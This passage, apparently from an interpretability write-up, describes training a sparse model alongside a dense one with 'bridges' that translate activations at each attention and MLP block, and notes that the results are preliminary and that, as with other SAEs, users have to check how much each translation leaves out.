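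To learn about ordinary models, the team trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at every attention and MLP block. If the translation is accurate, researchers can study a behaviour in the sparse model and draw conclusions about the dense one. The results so far are preliminary. Each bridge also works like an SAE whose features are the sparse model's activations, so, as with other SAEs, anyone using it has to check how much the translation leaves out.
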